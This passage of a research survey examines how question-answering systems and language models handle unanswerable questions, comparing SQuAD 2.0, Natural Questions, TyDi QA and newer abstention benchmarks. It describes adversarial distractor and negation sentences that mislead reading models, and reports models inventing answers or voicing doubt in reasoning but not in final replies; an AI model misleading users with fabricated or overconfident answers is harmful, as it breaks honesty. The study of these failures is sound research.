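Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in the other direction without selecting pairs for difficulty. They trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD's answerable questions and on the same questions paired with other paragraphs. When they chose those paragraphs at random, the system abstained on only 3% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. When they chose the paragraph that best matched the question's words but lacked the answer, it abstained on 43%. A system trained on SQuAD 2.0 itself abstained on 82%.

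They then tried to produce subtler examples automatically. A language model replaced random words in answerable questions, and the system being trained labelled the results. The researchers discarded a question if a paraphrase detector found its meaning unchanged but the system's answer had changed, or if the system gave the same wrong answer to both versions. In one case, a question about the home state of the singer Chris Daughtry was changed to ask about both him and Audrina Patridge, whom the paragraph doesn't mention. Adding such questions to the word-matched pairs raised abstention on SQuAD 2.0 to 62%, about halfway between 43% and 82%. This suggests that a system needs training on small changes of wording to recognise them.

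### A loss without a NULL span

Tran and Kretchmar designed a loss that doesn't give unanswerable questions a false answer span. It has two parts. In the first, which resembles the usual loss, an unanswerable sequence of *n* tokens has a target probability of 1/*n* for every token, so no token is favoured. In the second, the system judges each token separately, using the function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) to turn its score into a probability between 0 and 1. For the start scores of an unanswerable question, this part of the loss is

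−Σ log(1 − σ(*s_k*))

The end scores have a matching term. The total loss is twice the first part plus the second. The trained system abstains if the best span's combined score, *s_i* + *e_j*, is negative.

The size of a score now matters on its own, so adding 5 to every token's start score could turn an abstention into an answer, whereas the same change has no effect under the usual loss.

The two parts can pull in opposite directions, because the first part raises the score of any token whose probability is below 1/*n*. Tran and Kretchmar therefore checked that the second part always wins when it needs to. For an unanswerable question, the slope of the total loss with respect to *s_k* is

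2(*p_k* − 1/*n*) + σ(*s_k*)

where *p_k* is the token's probability in the first part. Training lowers *s_k* whenever this slope is positive. The first term is always above −2/*n*, which is about −0.005 for the 384-token sequences they used. If *s_k* is zero or more, the second term is at least 0.5. Training on an unanswerable question therefore always pushes down a score that isn't already negative.

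The full method also adds a second, invented answer to about a fifth of the answerable training questions. The table shows the effect of each change on systems trained on SQuAD 2.0, again averaged over three models.

| Training method | Answerable questions (F1) | Abstained, SQuAD 2.0 (%) | Abstained, AGent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 83.3 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| New loss | 80.7 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
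| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 81.1 | 65.7 |

The new loss alone raises abstention on AGent by 14.4 points. Tran and Kretchmar attribute 18.4 points to it in their text, but their table shows that 18.4 is the gain from the full method. The second answers account for the other 4 points.

Some of the improvement may come from abstaining more often, since the score on answerable questions falls by 5 points under the full method. A system trained with the usual loss would also abstain more if its developer required a larger margin over the marker's score, but the study doesn't compare the full method with such a system. The results on ACE-whQA suggest that more frequent abstention isn't the whole explanation. The full method raised abstention there by 14 points on competitive questions and 17.5 on non-competitive ones, while the average score on answerable questions stayed at about 66.

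The method barely narrowed the gap in the other direction, when the system was trained on AGent. Abstention rose from 27% to 34% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 79% to 85% on AGent itself, so the gap went from 52 points to 51.

### Distractor sentences

One might also expect training on SQuAD 2.0 to protect systems against the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD paragraphs in 2017, since these sentences resemble the question but differ in a detail, much like the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions. In one example, the question asks which body of water lies to the east of a region. The paragraph names the Colorado River, and the added sentence names a "Sea" to the west.

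*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* compares BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT trained on the first SQuAD with the same models trained on SQuAD 2.0. All the test questions are answerable. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three models.

| Training data | Original paragraphs | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| First SQuAD | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.0 | 57.4 |
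| SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer | 90.4 | 73.5 |

Under attack, systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 lose 26 points, slightly more than the 23 lost by systems trained on the first SQuAD, but they often fail by abstaining. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed a correct answer to NULL for 20.5% of the questions and to a wrong answer for 8%. The version trained on the first SQuAD, which couldn't abstain, changed a correct answer to a wrong one for 24.5%. SQuAD's scoring treats both kinds of failure alike, though a wrong answer would usually do a person more harm.

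When the researchers removed the option to answer NULL, the SQuAD 2.0 systems lost only 17 points, because they had often ranked the right answer just below NULL. Removing NULL helps only someone who already knows that the question has an answer, and a person searching for information doesn't know that.

The advantage also appeared on answerable queries from Natural Questions, with the annotated paragraph as context. A distractor roughly halved the average score, from 60.6 to 27.6 for systems trained on the first SQuAD and from 59.8 to 32.3 for SQuAD 2.0 systems that had to answer.

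The same researchers designed an attack that exploits the systems' tendency to abstain. They added a sentence that repeats most of the question but inserts "not" before an adjective. The average score of the SQuAD 2.0 systems fell from 83 to 25, and between 38% and 45% of the questions went from a correct answer to NULL. The researchers suspect that the systems find the sentence most like the question and use only that sentence to decide whether to answer. This would usually work on SQuAD 2.0, where one sentence is usually enough to tell whether the question is answerable. In a whole Wikipedia article, a sentence that contradicts the question is no evidence that the rest of the article lacks the answer.

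In SQuAD, every question has either one answer in its paragraph or none, so a system can learn that if one sentence conflicts with the question, no other sentence answers it. Tran and Kretchmar's second answers are meant to break this habit. To create one, they ran ten trained models on the question paired with ten other paragraphs and took the most common answer, provided it was clearly different from the real one. ChatGPT turned the question and this answer into a statement, which they inserted at a random point in the original paragraph. For a question about the 1948 resolution that made genocide a crime, the inserted sentence gives an invented "Resolution 46/3" as the answer. During training, either answer counts as correct.

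| Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | No attack | Distractor | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New loss | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

The new loss accounts for most of the improvement on AGent, but by itself it gives no protection against either attack. All of that protection comes from the second answers, which contribute only a small part of the gain under distribution shift. The second answers may not protect against other attacks, because the invented sentences are much like those in these two attacks, with both combining the question's wording with a false answer.

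### Tests with real queries

AGent imitates the way Natural Questions pairs questions with articles, but its questions come from SQuAD, whose writers were looking at a paragraph as they wrote. One AGent question is "When did Tesla make these claims?" A search engine user wouldn't ask this, because "these claims" refers to a passage the user hasn't seen. AGent also has none of the vague or broken queries that made up 38% of Asai and Choi's sample from Natural Questions, and each of its contexts is a single paragraph. The low scores of SQuAD 2.0 systems on AGent are therefore only indirect evidence about how they handle information-seeking questions.

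Tran and colleagues also tested this directly. They gave six models 2,331 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, each with the first 800 tokens of its article as context. For answerable questions, the context was the annotated long answer.

| Training data | Abstained on unanswerable queries (%) | Answerable queries (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 60.6 | 44.3 |
| AGent, from SQuAD | 78.7 | 41.1 |
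| AGent, from HotpotQA | 94.2 | 24.1 |

(The paper's summary gives 84.2 for the last group of models, but the six individual scores average 94.2.)

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on average on 79% of that dataset's unanswerable questions and 61% of those from Natural Questions, so the skill carries over but with a substantial loss. Their abstention rates on Natural Questions ranged from 43% for SpanBERT-large to 79% for RoBERTa-base. Training on AGent's SQuAD questions worked better for all of the six models except RoBERTa-large.

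The 94% greatly overstates how well those models tell unanswerable queries from answerable ones, because they also rejected many answerable queries. A system that always abstained would score 100 and 0 in the two columns, an average of 50. The three groups in the table average 52, 60 and 59. By this measure, training on SQuAD 2.0 is barely better than refusing every question.

That comparison is too harsh in one respect, because some of the queries labelled answerable can't really be answered from the paragraph alone. For "who dies in the lost city of z", the paragraph describes the deaths in the film but never mentions its title. The researchers examined 100 queries labelled answerable that a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 had rejected, and more than half had this problem.

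In another respect, the test is too easy. Articles in Natural Questions average about 8,400 tokens, so 800 tokens are less than a tenth of a typical page and leave out most of the passages that might mislead a system. The unanswerable queries also came with longer contexts than the answerable ones, which could by itself affect how often a system abstains. None of the models was trained on the unanswerable queries in Natural Questions, so the study doesn't show how much better such training would have been.

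Real queries also contain misspellings, such as "when did gim me gim me start", about the British comedy *Gimme Gimme Gimme*. The AGent paper tested RoBERTa-base on answerable SQuAD questions with up to four misspelled words. With four, F1 fell from 86 to 57 for the system trained on SQuAD 2.0 and from 89 to 35 for the one trained on AGent. A system trained to reject mismatched paragraphs may mistake a misspelled name for a different name.

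Fu and colleagues tested the opposite combination from AGent, using real queries and artificial pairing. BoolQ-3L adds unanswerable examples to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from Google, by pairing questions with passages that a search program retrieved. A system trained only on BoolQ and randomly mismatched passages abstained on 78% of these examples, compared with 88% for one trained on BoolQ-3L. Training on random mismatches had barely helped systems recognise unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. So a real query isn't necessarily hard to recognise as unanswerable if the passage is a poor enough match.

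In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on Natural Questions, and vice versa. Their scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions.

| F1 | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 48.7 |
| Trained on Natural Questions | 53.5 | 73.5 |

Half of the SQuAD 2.0 questions in this test are unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would score 50, only 3.5 points less than the system trained on Natural Questions. The researchers kept only the Natural Questions queries that had a long answer, and used that passage as the context. They counted a query as unanswerable if it had no short answer. One example is the question of why Queen Elizabeth signs her name "Elizabeth R", which the passage answers, but not in a few words. The experiment therefore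 shows that systems adapt poorly from one dataset to the other, but it doesn't test whether they notice missing information.

Sen and Saffari also found that, in all five datasets they studied, the more words an unanswerable question shared with its context, the fewer of their five systems recognised it as unanswerable. Search engines tend to return pages that share words with the query, so this should make it harder to recognise when a retrieved page lacks the answer.

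Few such tests have used TyDi QA. In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023) made unanswerable questions by taking answerable ones and replacing words with antonyms or names with other names, two of the most common changes in SQuAD 2.0. Adding these questions to the training data raised BERT-large's F1 on TyDi QA's minimal-answer task by 9.3 points. Training on edited questions can therefore help with information-seeking ones, though this comparison doesn't show whether mismatched articles would have helped more.

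Newer models may carry more over from one dataset to another. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict answerability from the internal activations of six current language models. They trained the classifiers on either SQuAD 2.0 or a version of MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, and tested them on the other. This version of MuSiQue makes questions unanswerable by replacing a paragraph needed for the answer with a similar one. The classifiers rated a random unanswerable example as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one 77% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, MuSiQue, like AGent, has questions that people built from passages.

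### Knowing that an answer is probably wrong

A system also has reason to abstain on unfamiliar questions because it may fail to find the answer even when the context contains it. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this problem with BERT trained on the first version of SQuAD. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, including Natural Questions, and all were answerable. The aim was to answer as many as possible while getting at least 80% of the answers right.

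BERT's own probabilities were a poor guide to when to abstain. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, that answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore accepted too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second, much simpler model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training data included 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, but none from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions with the calibrator, compared with 48% using BERT's own probabilities. If it had chosen perfectly when to abstain, it could have answered 75%.

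Training on SQuAD 2.0 didn't help with this task. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the error rate with the calibrator was 18.4% for a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 18.5% for one trained on the first SQuAD. The calibrator was also of little use for SQuAD 2.0's task. When Kamath and colleagues used low confidence as a sign that a question was unanswerable, the calibrator scored 54.0% on SQuAD 2.0 and BERT's own probabilities scored 53.1%. Always giving the most common response scored 48.9%. BERT's confidence was a poor guide because SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions look so much like the answerable ones BERT had trained on.

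## What do these questions test in today's language models?

Three well-known versions of Natural Questions and TyDi QA leave out every unanswerable question, so a language model can score highly on any of them without ever abstaining.

### The versions with only answerable questions

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* introduced both ORQA and the open-domain version of Natural Questions. In open-domain question answering, a system receives a question without an article and can search all of Wikipedia, so the researchers discarded the articles. They also kept only questions with a short answer of up to five tokens, which left 87,925 of the 307,373 training questions (29%). Google withholds the labels of the test questions, so the researchers tested on the 3,610 of 7,830 public development questions that qualified. An answer is correct if it matches a reference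 answer, ignoring details such as capital letters.

Another version of Natural Questions comes from a 2019 competition in which teams trained systems on six datasets and tested them on twelve others. For *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted all 18 datasets to one format, in which the answer is always a span of the context. They took only the Natural Questions examples with a short answer and used the long answer as the context, so systems read about 150 tokens on average instead of a whole article. They left out unanswerable questions because some of the datasets had none, and their attempts to generate them automatically introduced too many errors. The competition therefore tested robustness to distribution shift but not whether systems abstain when a question has no answer.

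The answerable-only version of TyDi QA is the gold-passage task, which Clark and colleagues used to compare training on TyDi QA with training on SQuAD. They adopted the format of the first SQuAD so that researchers could run existing SQuAD programs on their data.

A score on an answerable-only version measures how often a system finds or remembers an answer that exists, not what it would do if there were none. Wrong answers lose no points, so a system should always guess. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 answerable questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second invents answers to them, 3 of which happen to be right, and scores 63. For the same reason, the SQuAD 2.0 systems in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* did better on answerable questions when they could not abstain.

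### When the model has an answer in memory

Unlike an extractive system, a large language model writes its own answer and can use facts it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages for a question, and the model answers using both the passages and its parametric knowledge. If the passages lack the answer, the model may abstain, answer correctly from parametric knowledge or invent an answer.

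A current model asked when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD might reply "September 11, 2018" even though the article doesn't give the date. The answer is right, but it would count as wrong on Natural Questions because the label is NULL. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on what kind of missing information the test is about.

| What is missing | Example | Suitable response |
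|---|---|---|
| The answer isn't in this text | The DVD query with its Wikipedia article | NULL if the model may use only the text, otherwise the date |
| The answer is neither in the text nor in the model's memory | A question about an item added to a video game after the model's training | Admit this, or search elsewhere |
| Nobody has the answer | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | Explain that there is no answer yet |

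NULL labels given because retrieval failed to find the answer are relevant only to the first row. To test the same thing in a language model, a researcher has to tell the model not to use what it learned in training, and models don't always follow this instruction.

NoMIRACL, a dataset in 18 languages, shows this problem. As in TyDi QA, people wrote the questions before the passages were chosen. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, had native speakers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia text and write a question. A search program then retrieved up to ten passages from Wikipedia in the same language, and annotators judged whether each one was relevant. They found no relevant passage for 24,825 questions. For example, someone asked what the AC button on a calculator stands for, and the search found the article on calculators, which doesn't explain it.

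The model was prompted to read the passages and respond with either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", but the prompt had no explicit rule for when to use each reply. It is also odd to require a model that remembers what AC stands for to reply "I don't know" when the passages don't contain the answer. Aya-101 gave neither reply and instead answered from memory on 42% of the English questions that had a relevant passage.

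Thakur and colleagues tested models that are now old. GPT-4 classified 35.5% of the unanswerable questions as answerable, and the Llama 2 models did so for more than 80%. Their experiment with four prompts for Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced a more lasting result.

| Prompt | Claimed an answer when there was none (%) | Missed an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 25.5 |
| Tells the model that it is an evaluator | 48.7 | 19.2 |
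| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9 | 10.3 |
| Asks for an explanation first | 30.3 | 33.8 |

The two error rates always add up to between 64 and 68. Changing the prompt affected how often the model claimed an answer, but hardly improved its ability to tell useful passages from useless ones. A developer who tested only questions without an answer would have concluded that asking for an explanation solved a quarter of the problem.

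### Is the context sufficient?

In *Sufficient Context*, Google researchers Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports some plausible answer. This definition doesn't depend on having a reference answer. For "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

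The definition allows a context to be sufficient and wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one and counting only abstention as correct. An instruction to abstain worked well for small models when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a consistent result. This isn't surprising, because a model can reject a clear but false statement only if it has learned the correct answer. Natural Questions and TyDi QA don't test this skill, because their annotators looked for an answer in the article and didn't need to check it against other sources.

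Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each context was sufficient to answer its question, and its labels were right for 93% of 115 difficult examples, some of them from Natural Questions. They then tested several models from 2024 on three other datasets, FreshQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Crowdworkers wrote HotpotQA's questions while looking at two paragraphs, but the models received five passages that a search program had chosen, so the context could still lack the answer.

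With insufficient context, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training. Some of the other correct answers were lucky guesses at yes/no questions, and in others the passages supplied one fact and the model recalled the rest. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would have lost all these answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. For some models, this made the answers they gave 2% to 10% more accurate than using confidence alone.

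### Does retrieved text help a model abstain?

Those models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Users would want part of that drop, because the passages answered many of the questions.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. When the models could search Wikipedia, their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. (The paper reports average abstention without search as 54.7%, but its figures for the nine models average 53.6%.) Most of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped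 from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, so the harm from searching looks real but modest.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found the opposite. Their test uses dated versions of pages from the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*. A language model wrote 300 unanswerable questions from pages created after March 31, 2025, and the models under test could search only the wiki as of that date. Another 700 questions had answers in the older pages. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, correct abstention averaged 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

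One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct number is 4, but the game added the item after the cut-off, and the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and would provide 0 points. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up the figure 8. *DeclineCraft* counts only Gemma's reply as correct, because an item's absence from old pages doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

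The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of questions. Xie and colleagues chose unanswerable questions that are themselves faulty, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A model can recognise the fault without any retrieved text, and passages about tigers may only make the question seem answerable. The wording of the armor question doesn't show that it is unanswerable, but passages that list every other kind of horse armor suggest that something is missing. The armor question is therefore much closer to a factoid question in Natural Questions whose paired article lacks the answer, and the evidence suggests that retrieved text helps with questions of that kind.

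More searching can undo some of this benefit. When the models in *DeclineCraft* could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B at first abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature, but after another search it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Rewriting the search query and reordering the results by relevance also lowered abstention for all 12 models tested. A better search program finds passages closer to the answer, which are more misleading when the answer itself is missing.

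Thakur and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for why models made the fewest false claims in Swahili and Yoruba on NoMIRACL. They suggested that searching a small Wikipedia returns passages that have so little to do with the question that they are easy to reject. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bengali's Wikipedia is also small, yet GPT-3.5 claimed to find an answer for 95% of the unanswerable questions in Bengali, compared with 25% in Swahili.

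None of these later tests exactly reproduces the conditions of Natural Questions. Xie and colleagues took some of their answerable questions from it but none of their unanswerable ones, and they acknowledge that questions from real search logs might differ. A language model wrote the questions for *DeclineCraft* and could see the answers while doing so. But it didn't write them to exploit gaps in the passages that the tested model would receive, and in that respect they resemble questions from people seeking information. Both teams also took care to make answerable and unanswerable questions hard to tell apart without reading the context, whereas the wording of many queries in Natural Questions reveals which kind they are.

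### Reasoning and model size

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether more capable models abstain better. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets include SQuAD 2.0 but not Natural Questions or TyDi QA. The order of question and passage varies. Some questions came from search engines, while the researchers made others unanswerable by deleting information from mathematics and science problems.

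They grouped the questions by the reason for abstaining, such as that nobody knows the answer, the context lacks details, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. The 2024 and early 2025 models they tested did well mainly on questions whose answers nobody knows. Evidently, a model can recognise that a question has no known answer and still fail to notice when a text lacks details.

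Model size had almost no effect on abstention in Llama models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. *DeclineCraft* also found no significant link between abstention and size among 20 open models, or between abstention and release date among all 27 models. The larger models did answer more questions correctly. Twenty models are too few to rule out a modest effect of size on abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that neither larger models nor stronger reasoning models are consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

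Training a model to reason step by step can make it abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the reasoning text but not in the final answer. The researchers suspect that this training rewards definite answers because it uses problems whose answers a program can check. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found signs inside models that a problem was unsolvable, even when their replies gave a solution.

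Later evidence is less consistent. Xie and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high lowered correct abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions that could easily be due to chance. In *DeclineCraft*, switching on reasoning without retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention for 8 of 13 models and raised it for none. But in many cases where models stopped abstaining, they instead denied that the item existed, as with the copper armor, and the result changes if denials count as abstentions. With retrieved passages, the effect varied by model. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that more reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstain less when given impossible or ambiguous instructions for a robot, a rather different task. Reasoning therefore seems to harm abstention most when a model has no text to check its answer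 against, and its effect when the model has a retrieved page is still unclear.

Some of the newest models abstain often, but not always for the right reason. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then removed the correct answer.

| Model | Abstained with the right answer available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
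| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and the other six models showed no statistically significant change. The models chose among listed answers instead of searching an article, so this result doesn't predict how they would do on TyDi QA. But it shows why a high abstention rate means little unless we also know how often the same model abstains on answerable questions.

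Training and prompts can make models abstain more often, but the effect on answerable questions varies. Xie and colleagues raised abstention by 10 to 13 points with instructions, examples or a separate step in which the model judged whether the question was answerable. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points, a far better trade-off than Mistral-7B's on NoMIRACL. Fine-tuning had a larger drawback in *DeclineCraft*. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to abstain, correctly did so on 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for its base model, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that small models abstained unnecessarily. The same models often invented answers when a passage was incomplete and general knowledge seemed enough to fill the gap, so the prompt has to specify whether the model may use knowledge from outside the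 passage.

### Can researchers still use the old questions?

The labels in Natural Questions stay valid for a system that reads only the saved Wikipedia page, but they can become outdated for a model that also uses what it learned in training. For example, the page for "when does season 15 of ncis come out" might not have given the date, but a model trained years later may have read it many times. Its answer would then be correct but would not match the dataset's label. Labels can also become outdated for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win the 2030 World Cup.

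Searching an old collection of texts can also affect abstention. Xie and colleagues let six models search either a 2018 or a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. With the older copy, correct abstention was 47.9% instead of 50.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions was 71.1% instead of 71.4%. These differences are small, but the study didn't select questions whose answers change. Kirichenko and colleagues included such questions from FreshQA and treated them as unanswerable if the answer had changed since the model's training. On FreshQA, models with higher accuracy on the other questions tended to abstain less.

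Contamination, meaning that a model saw test items in training, is harder to measure. Keeping the test labels of Natural Questions secret doesn't protect the open-domain version, whose test questions come from development data that has been public since 2019. If a model answers these questions correctly without an article, a developer can't tell whether it memorised the dataset or learned the fact elsewhere. For this reason, *DeclineCraft* tested for leaks with questions about events after each model's training, which the model should be unable to answer. Its researchers can also move the cut-off date forward and generate new questions for future models.

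Answers that annotators missed become a bigger problem as models improve. If 8% of the unanimous NULL labels in Natural Questions are wrong, as in Asai and Choi's sample, a perfect model would abstain on only 92% of the questions with those labels, and would score lower than a model that missed the same answers as the annotators.

Re-annotation could correct many of these labels. A model such as the one Joren and colleagues used could check every page in full, which the annotators had no time to do. But its error rate of 7% is about as high as the rate of missed answers, so it would be more useful for flagging doubtful labels for people to review. A new test could also require the model to point to the passage that supports its answer, as the original datasets did. This would distinguish answers the annotators missed from answers the model recalled from training.

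Collecting new questions, as Riley and colleagues did using TyDi QA's method, avoids ageing and contamination for a while. *DeclineCraft* is easier to renew because a language model writes its questions, but it covers only one video game, and its questions don't come from people seeking information. New search queries would most directly replace those in Natural Questions, but only a company that runs a search engine can easily collect them.
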